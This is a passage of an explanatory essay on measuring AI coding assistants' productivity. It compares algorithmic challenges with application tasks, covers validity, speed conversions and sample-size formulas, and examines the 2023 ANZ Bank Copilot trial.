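# Algorithmic coding challenges and application development as test tasks for AI coding assistants

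## What a test of a coding assistant is meant to measure

In mid-2023 the Australian bank ANZ tested GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as an engineer types. The experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Tool on Engineering at ANZ Bank* (Chatterjee, Liu and colleagues, 2024), used algorithmic questions instead of the application work typical of the engineers' jobs, because the engineers had little time for it. To use the result, a reader has to know how well speed on such questions predicts speed on the engineers' usual work.

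### The work, the tools and the tasks

Programmers spend less of their week writing code than outsiders tend to think. A company keeps each program in a codebase, or repository, which holds the project's files and their history. To change the program, a programmer has to work out what the customer wants, find the relevant files, edit them and run the tests. The programmer then submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Programmers spend much of their remaining time discussing designs, dealing with bugs that users report, following security rules and helping new colleagues.

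*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in the summer of 2024 about how they had divided their last working week among sixteen activities. They reported spending about 12% of their time on meetings and other communication, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on code review. An earlier study at Microsoft, *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues), collected 5,971 responses and also concluded that developers spend little time on development. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (2021) quotes that study's typical workday as 17% coding and 15% meetings. All of these figures are self-reported, so the exact shares deserve little weight, but even the higher figure for coding leaves more than four fifths of the day for other activities.

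An AI coding assistant is software, built on a language model, that suggests, writes or changes code for a programmer. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text and code to produce a plausible continuation of its input. Early assistants mostly completed a line or function the programmer had begun. A coding agent carries out a whole task by itself, reading files, editing them, running the tests and trying again when they fail. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) defines such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the surrounding software through which the model acts on files, and dates the arrival of coding agents in the mainstream to the launch of Claude Code in February 2025.

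Coding assistants have also changed the job. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later, and 82% reported spending less time writing code. Effort had moved towards directing the assistant and judging and correcting its output, which Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. When Ververs and colleagues surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026, about half used coding agents at least daily. Nearly all of them still held the human developer accountable for an agent's mistakes. A test that times only the writing of code therefore covers a shrinking part of what programmers do.

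Most tests use one of two kinds of task. An algorithmic challenge is a short, self-contained problem with a full specification and a checkable answer, like those common in contests and job interviews. One example is to take a list of numbers and return the length of the longest stretch in which each number exceeds the one before it. An application task is work on a program that people use or could use, and it usually involves several files. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) includes a real example, which is to fix a function that splits text into sentences but returns every extra exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence.

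A programmer can solve the number problem from its wording alone, but to repair the sentence splitter, they must find the function, understand why it behaves as it does, and change it without breaking other code that relies on it.

### Three questions

People who ask whether an assistant "works" may want to know what the model can do alone, how much faster a person finishes a set task with it, or how much more useful software an organisation produces once its staff have it. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

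Researchers use benchmarks to measure the model alone. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually with no human taking part, in which an automated grader runs tests to decide whether the model's code counts as correct. To measure a person's speed, researchers run randomised experiments, in which chance decides which people or tasks get the AI tool.

There is no agreed way to measure an organisation's output. Companies count what they can, such as lines of code or pull requests. *EngThrive* (2026), a paper on how Microsoft measures productivity among tens of thousands of its developers, warns against treating such counts of activity as measures of outcomes like value, speed and quality. It argues that the resulting systems are "precise but wrong" and that staff learn to game them.

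A gain on one of these counts does not necessarily bring a gain on another. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from real repositories. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users through the suspension and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 throughout. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects consistent with the data, ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the effect may well have been zero.

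The merge rate is weak evidence that the eleven-point benchmark gain produced no extra work. Before the model came out, the Fable 5 users were already merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, which left little room for improvement. Hua also found that, in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them. Such a merge shows that someone finished something, but not how difficult it was or whether anybody needed it.

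Speed on a set task also diverges from value to an organisation because people change how they spend their day when they have the tool. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives an example in a note on task substitution. An engineer spends eight hours on four documents and four pull requests, at an hour each. An assistant then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up the documents.

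An experiment that gave this engineer a single pull request would measure a doubling of speed. The work that used to fill the engineer's day now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. The engineer uses the free time to write more pull requests and finishes four documents and eight pull requests in the eight-hour day. That work would have taken twelve hours without the assistant, so the gain is 50%.

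The gain in value falls between those last two figures. If value equals the square root of documents times pull requests, as METR supposes for illustration, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%. The figures differ more when the assistant has a larger effect. If pull requests that once took five hours now take one, METR's three measures become 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new tasks.

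The ordering depends on people knowing how much the tool helps with each task and dividing their time accordingly. The trial by Becker and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do. Developers using the tools of early 2025 believed afterwards that AI had cut their completion times by 20%, when it had lengthened them by 19%.

Self-reports at least show the expected gap between speed and value. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked the same people in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

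Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, has tried to calculate the step from code to value for one company. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa combines code and all other work with the Cobb-Douglas function, the simplest standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

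Here Y is research output, c the amount of code, o the amount of everything else, and β the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If o stays fixed while code grows by a factor of M, research output grows by a factor of M^β. With β = 0.5, eight times as much code would produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

Kwa's own central estimate is slightly lower, around 2.5, because AI-written code may be wordier and some of it may have little value. The note presents this as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

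### Internal, external and construct validity

A study has internal validity if the tool alone accounts for the difference between the groups it compares. A trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025 had a problem with internal validity. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they had to do without AI. Some developers then left no-AI tasks unfinished, and one finished none of theirs. If developers abandon the long tasks, the no-AI group looks faster than it should, despite the random assignment.

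External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks and settings. In the same trial, between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The results therefore cover only tasks that developers were still willing to do without AI, and METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real gain. Results from short puzzles may likewise not hold for large codebases, such as the repositories in the trial by Becker and colleagues, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

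A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. Lines of code have poor construct validity as a measure of productivity. Kwa notes that in the same early-2025 trial, ten developers had tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was available. Anyone counting lines would have reported a rise in output, even though AI made the work take longer. Pull request counts have a similar weakness, since a developer can split one change into three.

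*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmarks for language models, traces construct validity to psychological testing and divides it into parts. Face validity means that a test looks like a fair representation of what it is meant to measure. Content validity means that its tasks cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure. Other parts require that scores correlate with scores on tests of similar abilities, and only with those.

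An algorithmic challenge has good face validity as a test of programming, because solving it plainly is programming. Its content validity depends on what people claim it measures. It covers nearly all of the skill needed for contest problems, but it leaves out the unclear requests, existing code and code review that are part of professional software development.

Researchers have not settled on what to measure when they study coding assistants. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers on coding assistants and developer productivity and counted 187 different markers, of which a typical study used about five. Studies reported even completion time in several ways, including minutes, percentage changes and agreement with a survey statement. Wittig and colleagues conclude that one can usually compare the direction of such findings but not their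 size.

### Converting between measures of speed

When studies report times or task counts, the results can be converted to a common scale. If a tool cuts completion time by a fraction r, the task takes 1 − r of the old time, and the programmer works at 1/(1 − r) times the old speed. A 50% time reduction means twice the speed, and a 90% reduction means ten times. Conversely, a programmer who works at s times the old speed cuts completion time by a fraction 1 − 1/s.

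Most of the confusion comes from the word "faster", which can refer to time or speed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, had developers write a small web server and reported that those with GitHub Copilot finished "55.8% faster". *Dear Diary* (2024) correctly restates this as a 55.8% reduction in programming time, which is about 2.3 times the speed. Reading the phrase as 1.558 times the speed would imply a time reduction of only 36%. Becker and colleagues define their measure as the expected time with AI divided by the expected time without it, minus one, so −50% means half the time. They acknowledge in a footnote that "speedup" strictly refers to rates.

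Counts of completed tasks must be converted to estimate the time saved per task. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) combined experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies and found that access to a code-completion assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. If hours and the size of tasks stayed the same, each task took 1/1.26 of its former time, or about 21% less. If developers began splitting their work into smaller tasks, the true saving would be smaller. The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error of 10.3 percentage points implies a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46% more tasks, or 6% to 32% less time per task.

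| Study | Tool | Reported result | Time per task (without AI = 1) | Speed (without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | 55.8% less time | 0.44 | 2.3 |
| Chatterjee and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, 2023 | 42% less time | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| Cui and colleagues | Code-completion assistant | 26% more tasks | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Becker and colleagues | Mainly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% more time | 1.19 | 0.84 |

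Tasks measured on the same scale can still differ, and the time saved on one task is not a measure of the time saved over a working week. A developer whose week matches the averages that Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 spends 11% of it coding. If an assistant cuts coding time by 55.8% and nothing else changes, the developer saves about 6% of the week. If coding takes up 17% of the week, the saving is between 9% and 10%. Coding agents now also handle debugging, tests and documentation, so they can speed up a larger part of the week's work, although the time people spend directing and checking them reduces the saving.

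## How algorithmic challenges differ from application work, and what each costs to use

Both kinds of task can come from the same subject, such as a hypothetical company that rents out meeting rooms through a website and has to deal with overlapping bookings.

### One problem in two forms

As an algorithmic challenge, the problem might read: given a list of time intervals, return the largest number that overlap at any one moment, where an interval ending at 11:00 does not overlap one starting at 11:00. For the intervals 9:00–11:00, 10:00–12:00 and 11:00–13:00, the answer is two. Without the rule about shared endpoints, three would also be a defensible answer.

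The usual solution treats each interval as two events, a start that adds one to a running total and an end that subtracts one. The programmer sorts the events by time, putting ends before starts when they coincide, and goes through them in order. The answer is the highest total reached, and the code takes about ten lines. A programmer who doesn't know this method might instead count, for every start time, how many intervals contain it. This also gives the correct answer, but the work grows with the square of the number of intervals, so the program may exceed the grader's time limit on long lists.

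The application task begins when several customers complain that they arrived to find somebody else in the room they had booked. Nobody knows why, so the programmer has to find where the program creates bookings, which may include the public website, a phone app and a screen for staff. Each should check that the room is free. The check is a single line of code, since two bookings overlap if each starts before the other ends, and that line may well be correct already.

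The fault could lie in time zones. If the website saves bookings in London time and the phone app saves them in universal time, the two are an hour apart all summer, and even a correct overlap check can let a double booking through. The fault could also lie in simultaneous requests. If two customers book at the same instant and the program looks up the room for both before saving either booking, it finds the room free each time and saves both. A better overlap check would not prevent this. The usual remedy is a database rule that rejects any booking that conflicts with an existing one. But the programmer usually can't add this rule while the old double bookings are still in the table, so someone must first decide which customers lose their rooms.

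The programmer then updates the tests, adds one that sends two requests at once, and submits a pull request. A reviewer may want the time conversion moved into a function the rest of the program already uses. All this might take a day and produce thirty lines of code, with no code for counting overlapping intervals.

Application work is harder than algorithmic challenges in some ways and easier in others. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) classifies programming work separately by scope, which is how much of a codebase the change touches, and by logical complexity, which is how much reasoning the algorithm demands. It rates most problems on LeetCode, a website for job interview practice, as medium in complexity, difficult contest problems as high, and programs that only create, read, update and delete records as low. Algorithmic challenges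 therefore combine a very small scope with a fair amount of logic, while much application work has a large scope and little logic. An assistant could be good at one without being good at the other.

### How the differences affect the measured benefit

A challenge's specification is complete, so a programmer can paste it into an assistant as the prompt and read the answer. The assistant can help with nearly all of the task. With the double bookings, the programmer can't describe the desired change until someone has found the cause. Only colleagues know some of the missing facts, such as which customer should keep the room, and an assistant doesn't shorten the wait for their reply.

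Vague requests also produce wrong code. Gu and colleagues point out that longer programs involve more decisions that the request left open, and that the model makes these decisions without telling the user. They describe a request to add support for a new file format to astropy, a library for astronomers. Developers who add a format normally support both reading and writing it, but the models that attempted the task implemented only reading. Gu and colleagues also observe that models rarely ask for clarification where a human developer would. Both habits reduce the benefit on application work, because the programmer finds the omission later and has to fix it. An experimenter can remove much of this difference between application tasks and algorithmic challenges by writing a full specification, and often has to, since participants would otherwise build different things, but the experiment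 then leaves out the work of finding out what to build.

Surrounding code can raise or lower the result, depending on the tool. An algorithmic challenge has no surrounding code, whereas the programmer in the bookings example may spend most of the day reading it. An assistant that only completes the current line helps little with that reading, but a coding agent that searches the repository and traces a booking through it could save hours. The gap between the two kinds of task should therefore depend on the generation of assistant, and a gap measured with a 2022 completion tool is a poor guide to one measured with a 2026 agent. In 2025, Gu and colleagues still listed reliable code generation in large codebases as an unsolved problem.

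An AI assistant can save little time on a very short task, because writing the prompt and checking the answer also take time. If a programmer would solve a problem unaided in six minutes, and prompting and checking take three, the assistant can save at most half the time, even if it answers correctly and instantly. On a longer task this overhead matters less, but the model has more chances to make a mistake. If a change needs ten edits and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time.

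Large changes can still suit AI very well when the logic is simple and repetitive. Suppose the company decides to replace an old date function in four hundred places. A person would need days, while an assistant can produce the edits quickly, and the existing tests will catch many of the mistakes. Gu and colleagues make the same point about migrations, in which a company moves code to a new version, library or language. They write that current tools may excel where the scope is large and the logic is simple, as in converting types or updating calls to a library, but struggle with changes that cross the boundaries between components. AI can therefore save more work on some application tasks than on algorithmic challenges, even though the challenges are clean and self-contained.

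Codebases have unwritten standards too. Gu and colleagues mention house styles, legal and company requirements, and design patterns that a newcomer can learn only from the existing code. They cite an earlier finding that pull requests get merged faster when their style matches the existing code. Pull request comments give some idea of how much reviewers care about style. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) classified 100 randomly chosen comments from open-source projects in each of three programming languages. Requests about names, formatting, documentation or rearrangement made up 67% of the comments in Java, 40% in Python and 35% in C++. Another 10% to 30% discussed what the program was supposed to do.

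An automated grader for algorithmic challenges usually ignores these matters. Clumsy code with bad names earns full marks if its output is right, even though a reviewer would send it back in a pull request. An experiment on application work captures the time spent fixing such faults only if it keeps timing until the reviewer is satisfied. If timing stops when the participant first hands in the work, the assistant gets credit for speed, and the work left to the reviewer isn't counted.

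The way correctness is checked also changes how people use the assistant. With a reliable grader, a participant can submit the assistant's code unread and ask for another version if it fails. Someone has to read the double-booking fix carefully, because tests that make one booking at a time will pass whether or not the program handles simultaneous requests. This checking takes up some of the time saved in writing the code.

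However, weak checking can exaggerate the benefit. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, collected working times from 61 software engineering tasks and warned that in most of the experiments, some participants had saved time at the expense of quality instead of working until their solution was complete and correct. If an assistant makes it easier to produce something that looks finished, the AI group may stop sooner for that reason alone. One safeguard is to send unsatisfactory work back. Jørgensen, in *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions*, compared developers only on solutions of acceptable quality, so those whose work fell short had to improve it.

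Such checking takes labour, and so does preparing for it. Mohammed and colleagues wrote scoring guides for open-ended questions about real code, with points for each fact that a good answer should contain. Each guide took an average of twelve person-hours to develop and refine, or about 180 hours for all fifteen questions, which required only explanations as answers. Once someone has written the tests for an algorithmic challenge, scoring another thousand solutions takes almost no labour.

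Another weakness of algorithmic challenges is that the model may already have been exposed to them. The interval problem, for example, is a well-known interview question with many published solutions. Gu and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. The test itself may be on the web. Developers may accidentally reproduce test problems when they generate practice problems for a model, because the number of interview questions is limited. They may also tune the model until it does well on a particular test. Any of these raises the assistant's measured benefit above its benefit on a new problem of the same difficulty.

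Application tasks taken from open-source repositories may also be in a model's training data, since those repositories are on the web. A private company's booking system is much less likely to be there, although thousands of similar systems are. Training on similar systems is different from contamination. If everyday web code looks much the same everywhere, a model that has seen a lot of it will be useful at work, and a test that includes such code measures a real advantage. The results are misleading only when the test tasks are more familiar to the model than the work they represent.

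Participants' prior knowledge may matter as much. An assistant may save an hour of thought for someone who has never seen the method behind the interval solution, but it will save a few minutes at most for someone who has practised for interviews and can write the solution from memory. In application work, the person who wrote the booking system already knows where it creates bookings, and may need longer to explain the situation to an assistant than to make the change. Application work favours AI when the participant is new to the system or, however experienced, has to use an unfamiliar library, because looking things up then takes much of the time and a model trained on the library's documentation can answer at once.

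*Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how easily people can maintain code, shows how long learning can take, even though the task was done without AI. The longest of 72 completion times came from an advanced Java developer who had last used the language several versions earlier. This developer estimated spending 12 to 16 hours studying the current tools, 2 to 4 making the required test pass, and 8 to 12 tidying the code. The study recorded 13 hours, the sum of the midpoints of the last two estimates, so it appears to have left out the studying. Experiments that compare people with and without AI must also decide whether to count learning time. If AI mainly shortens the learning, experiments that leave it out will miss most of the benefit.

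### Control, realism and generality

In an experiment, making the task more realistic makes a clean comparison harder, and vice versa. The psychologist Joseph McGrath argued in 1981 that no study can maximise control, realism and generality at the same time. In *Guidelines for Conducting Software Engineering Research*, Stol and Fitzgerald apply his argument to programming using the ABC framework, which they had introduced in *The ABC of Software Engineering Research*. A stands for the actors to whom a finding should generalise, B for the behaviour the researcher wants to measure precisely, and C for the context, which should be realistic.

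These aims conflict because each requires a different kind of study. To measure precisely, the researcher has to give everyone the same task, tools and conditions, and people then no longer work as they normally would. To keep the setting natural, the researcher has to leave people with their own projects and habits. Then no two of them do the same thing, many influences vary at once, and the findings are specific to that workplace. Findings that hold for a whole profession require a large and varied sample. In practice that usually means a questionnaire, and the researcher then neither controls nor observes what people do.

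Studies of AI coding assistants fit this scheme fairly well. An experiment that uses algorithmic challenges is a laboratory experiment, which gives the researcher a lot of control. An experiment that gives everyone the same small application to work on is what Stol and Fitzgerald call an experimental simulation, in which the researcher builds a setting that imitates a particular kind of real one. A study that randomly assigns whether developers may use AI on their own tasks is a field experiment, which is more realistic but harder to control. Surveys such as those by Vella and Blincoe reach more people but record less of what they do.

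Becker and colleagues ran into the conflict in their field experiment. They had planned to assign tasks in blocks, which makes the AI and no-AI groups more alike than chance alone would and so gives a more precise result. This method requires many tasks from each developer, but the developers' real lists of issues were too short, so after 25 issues the researchers switched to a simulated coin flip for each one. With algorithmic challenges, they could have made the lists as long as they liked.

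Stol and Fitzgerald conclude that critics should not fault a study for a weakness inherent in its method. They complain that reviewers dismiss experiments because students solved "toy" problems, and case studies because their results can't be generalised statistically. This is fair advice for reviewers, but it leaves open how far results on toy problems apply to ordinary work.

McGrath's argument also concerns maximums, and most studies are far from any maximum, so money can often buy more realism without much loss of control. Sjøberg, Anda and colleagues made this case in *Conducting Realistic Experiments in Software Engineering* in the early 2000s, when typical experiments had students solve small pen-and-paper exercises, usually for no more than an hour. They asked for realistic tasks, participants and environments, and treated these as separate requirements because a professional can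 do a realistic task in an unrealistic way. In their own student experiments, most participants felt they were taking an exam and asked afterwards how they had done.

They recommend choosing tasks by recording what kinds of work occur in a real workplace and how often, then drawing a representative sample. One of the studies they cite based its tasks on 109 randomly sampled maintenance jobs. This is a stricter standard than picking a task that looks typical. A test of AI coding assistants would need to include dull repetitive edits, vague complaints and unfamiliar libraries about as often as they occur at work, so that the mechanisms described above affect the results about as much as they affect real work.

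The group paid no more than $70,000 in total to hire 130 professionals from nine consultancies for one day each, working at their usual workplaces with professional tools. That was less than it cost to employ a junior researcher for a year, and the group argued that researchers should apply for such money as others do for supercomputers. Realistic experiments also carry risks. Before another study, a broken fibre cable forced the group to send 44 consultants home for the day, at a direct loss of $20,000.

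An application task has to fit into the time participants will give. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) aimed for a task of about two hours, in line with related studies of AI. The first pilot participant took two and a half hours, so the researchers dropped the part that mattered least for security, leaving four of the original five. They then hired three freelancers for a further pilot, one for each condition. One withdrew on learning that they would have to work without AI, and the researchers decided not to tell later participants that the study was comparing AI tools. Withholding this protects the comparison, but it also makes the situation less like ordinary work, where people know which tools they have and why.

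Hannay and Jørgensen, in *The Role of Deliberate Artificial Design Elements in Software Engineering Experiments*, question whether experiments should aim for realism. Their example is a feather and a lead ball falling at the same rate in a vacuum. Such a vacuum does not occur naturally on Earth, and creating one isolates the effect of gravity from that of air resistance. An artificial programming task can likewise isolate one factor. A researcher who suspects that assistants help mainly by sparing people the recall of standard methods could give half the participants a hint that names the method. If the benefit of AI largely disappears among those with the hint, the suspicion gains support. A short problem suits this test better than a booking system, where many other factors vary.

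Artificial tasks can also show that an effect exists, or that it persists under unfavourable conditions. If an assistant helps even programmers who know the method by heart, it will probably help others too. Hannay and Jørgensen reject using artificial tasks as an easy substitute for realistic ones. They suggest that time spent on such obviously flawed studies might be better spent on questions for which artificiality is an advantage. By that standard, algorithmic challenges are useful for finding out why an assistant helps but poorly suited to measuring how much it will help a company.

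### How many people an experiment needs

Application tasks are more realistic, but they cost more per participant and usually need more participants. They need more mainly because programmers differ greatly in speed. In Prechelt's collection of data on 614 people, the typical member of the slower half took about twice as long as the typical member of the faster half. A famous claim from the 1960s put the ratio between the slowest and the fastest at 28 to 1, but Prechelt showed that this number came from twelve people, that it mixed two working conditions, and that some of the slowest had used a more laborious programming language.

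To plan an experiment, a researcher expresses this variation as a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the times spread. Taking the logarithm of each time first is convenient for two reasons. It reduces the influence of the long tail of very slow cases, and it turns a given percentage saving into the same difference for everyone. For example, a 20% time reduction always changes the logarithm by ln 0.8, or −0.223.

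Two sources suggest a standard deviation of about 0.5 on this scale when people do the same task. Prechelt found that the standard deviation of the raw times was typically about half the mean. If the times are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, this corresponds to 0.47. Jørgensen analysed 21 programming tasks and found the lognormal among the best-fitting distributions. The standard deviation of productivity in his analysis was on average 0.55 times the mean, which corresponds to 0.51.

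Suppose that one group does a task with AI and a separate group does the same task without it. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% time reduction, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. This chance of detection is called the power of the study. With σ for the standard deviation of log time, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 0.8)²

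The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and stand for the 5% threshold and the 80% power. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives 79 people per group. With σ = 1.0, it gives about 315, because the number grows with the square of σ. The size of the true effect matters just as much:

| True time reduction | People per group if σ = 0.5 | People per group if σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 354 | 1,414 |
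| 20% | 79 | 315 |
| 50% | 8 | 33 |

(A more exact calculation adds one or two people to the smallest groups.)

A standard deviation of 1.0 would mean that the typical slow participant takes almost four times as long as the typical fast one. Application tasks are longer and offer more ways to get lost, but Prechelt looked for greater variation in longer tasks and did not find it; if anything, the longer tasks in his collection showed less. However, his data came largely from students with similar training, and he expected more variation in practice. A value of 1.0 is more plausible when participants have mixed backgrounds, or when each participant works on different tasks, since the length of the tasks then adds to the variation between people.

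Algorithmic challenges permit a far cheaper design. Since they are short and plentiful, each person can do six with AI and six others without it, and the researcher compares people with themselves. A generally fast programmer is fast in both halves, so that difference cancels out. Let ρ be the correlation between two log times by the same person, which measures how far someone who is quick at one problem tends to be quick at another. The number of people needed is now

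n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [2σ²(1 − ρ) / 6] / (ln 0.8)²

With σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, this comes to 9.2, so about 10 people are enough, instead of 158. The assumed correlation is cautious, because Jørgensen attributed only about 30% of the variation in productivity to changes within the same developer. That would allow a correlation as high as 0.7, in which case four people would be enough in theory.

The same design is hard to use with application tasks. Participants can't be tested twice on fixing the double bookings, because the second time they already know the cause, and twelve comparable application tasks would take each participant a week or more. Ten people solving twelve twenty-minute problems each need 40 hours in total, while two groups of 79 doing a two-hour application task need 316. If the task took a whole day, at the daily rate Sjøberg and colleagues paid, the study would cost about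 $85,000 in early-2000s prices, or about $340,000 with σ = 1.0.

Many researchers have instead used too few people. Kampenes (2007), in *Quality of Design, Analysis and Reporting of Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 113 experiments published between 1993 and 2002 and found that their statistical power was generally unacceptably low. Small experiments miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 20 people in each group and σ = 0.5, a measured time reduction is significant only if it is at least 27%. If the true reduction is 20%, every significant result in favour of the tool will overstate it. The 2026 study of software security did include an advance calculation of sample size, which gave 159 participants in three groups for a medium effect by the usual convention.

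The ten-person design seems sufficient partly because the formula leaves out two factors, one of which is that people differ in how much they gain. Suppose the average time reduction is 20%, but individual gains vary on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.3. About two thirds of people then fall between a 41% reduction and an 8% increase, and the experiment needs about 24 people to estimate the average for programmers in general. Giving each person more problems would help only a little, since the variation between people would remain.

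The formula also leaves out differences between problems. If every participant does the same six problems with AI and the same other six without it, one set may be easier. If problem difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, two random sets of six will typically differ by 0.29, which is more than the 0.223 effect the experiment is meant to detect. Randomly assigning problems to the two conditions for each person, or swapping the sets for half the participants, prevents this from biasing the comparison.

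Neither precaution helps if the assistant is much better at some problems than at others. It may solve one immediately because the answer was in its training data, then mislead every participant on the next. Suppose the gain varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the experiment finds an average time reduction of 20% on its twelve problems. Even with thousands of participants, the true average for algorithmic challenges in general could be anywhere between about 5% and 32%, and only testing more problems would narrow that range.

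## Experiments that set programmers short algorithmic problems

ANZ Bank's 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot used almost the same design as the ten-person example above, in which each participant solves six problems with AI and six others without it. Although the bank had over 5,000 engineers to recruit from, most of the data never arrived, so the headline figure of 42% is based on much less evidence than the size of the trial suggests.

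### Twelve Python problems at ANZ

The trial began in mid-June 2023 and lasted six weeks. More than 100 software, cloud and data engineers volunteered. After two weeks of preparation, they spent two weeks using Copilot for a range of suggested purposes and answering surveys about it. The experiment ran for the last two weeks. Chatterjee and colleagues randomly split the participants in half within each level of experience and gave everyone the same six Python problems. One half could use Copilot, while the other had to switch it off but could search the web or consult Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. A week later everyone got six new problems, and the halves swapped conditions.

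The engineers solved the problems alongside their daily work, and nobody monitored them. For each problem, they uploaded their code and reported in a survey how many minutes they had spent. The mean was 30.98 minutes without Copilot and 17.86 minutes with it, a reduction of 42%. The median fell from 20 minutes to 10. Engineers with Copilot also spent a smaller share of their time debugging. Debugging took up no more than a fifth of the time in 53% of the reports with Copilot, compared with 29% of those without.

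The project team checked code quality with unit tests and SonarQube. The unit tests ran the code and compared its output with the right answer to measure how much of each solution worked. SonarQube, a program that inspects code without running it, counted bugs, security vulnerabilities and "code smells" (signs of poor structure that make code harder to maintain). The team compared each person's results with and without Copilot using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones are mostly in the same direction.

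| Outcome | People compared | With Copilot | p-value, one-sided | p-value, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per problem | 22 | Less time | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Share of unit tests passed | 17 | 12.86% higher | 0.060 | 0.12 |
| Bugs | 17 | Fewer | 0.033 | 0.07 |
| Code smells | 17 | Fewer | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Security vulnerabilities | – | Too few to test | – | – |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if Copilot had no effect. The bank used one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit. Doubling the p-values, as in the last column, allows for the possibility of harm. After doubling, the results for time and code smells are still significant at the usual 5% level, but the result for bugs is not. The gain in unit tests was not significant even before doubling.

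The result for bugs also depends on very few people. The published test statistic is zero, so nobody in the comparison had more bugs with Copilot than without. But if all 17 people had produced fewer bugs with Copilot, the p-value would have been below 0.00001. The p-value of 0.033 is about what the test gives when only four or five people show any difference. The others presumably had no bugs in either condition.

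### How far to trust the 42%

With 12 problems each, more than 100 engineers could have submitted over 1,200 reports, but they submitted about 200. The analysis excluded six duplicates and 22 reports on problems the engineer had failed to solve. That left 172 reports, 90 with Copilot and 82 without. The 42% figure compares all 172, but the significance test covers only 22 people, and Chatterjee and colleagues do not give the average saving for those 22.

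A sample of 22 is large enough in itself, since a test with ten people could have detected a smaller effect under the assumptions of the earlier calculation. The test result is also clear, because the ranks of the people who were slower with Copilot added up to only 26, compared with about 126 expected if Copilot had made no difference.

The missing reports are a bigger problem. An engineer who got stuck without Copilot may have given up and sent nothing, which would make the average without Copilot too low. Another who found Copilot useless may have lost interest in the trial, which would make Copilot look too good. Swapping the groups cancels out any difference in difficulty between the two weeks only if people take part in both. With five of six reports missing, many of the remaining ones could have come from engineers who had Copilot in the easier week.

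Leaving out the 22 unsolved attempts could also have changed the result considerably. Chatterjee and colleagues do not report how long these attempts took or how many involved Copilot. If each took an hour and all were with Copilot, including them would raise the average time with Copilot to 26 minutes and shrink the time reduction to 16%. If each took an hour and all were without Copilot, the reduction would grow to 52%. The true figure probably lies well inside this range, but the omission matters because an employer pays the same for an hour of work whether or not the attempt succeeds.

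The times are self-reported, and all the quartiles are multiples of five, which suggests that participants rounded. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that any under-reporting would have affected both conditions equally. This is doubtful, because participants knew whether they were using Copilot and, according to the same paper, were probably enthusiastic about it. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, but they were judging its effect over many tasks, which is harder than noting the minutes spent on one short problem. Rounding and optimism could account for part of ANZ's result but are unlikely to have halved the median alone.

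The paper also contradicts itself about who gained most. The text says that Copilot was most helpful to expert Python programmers, while a table shows the largest improvement among beginners. The contradiction partly disappears if the text refers to minutes and the table to percentages:

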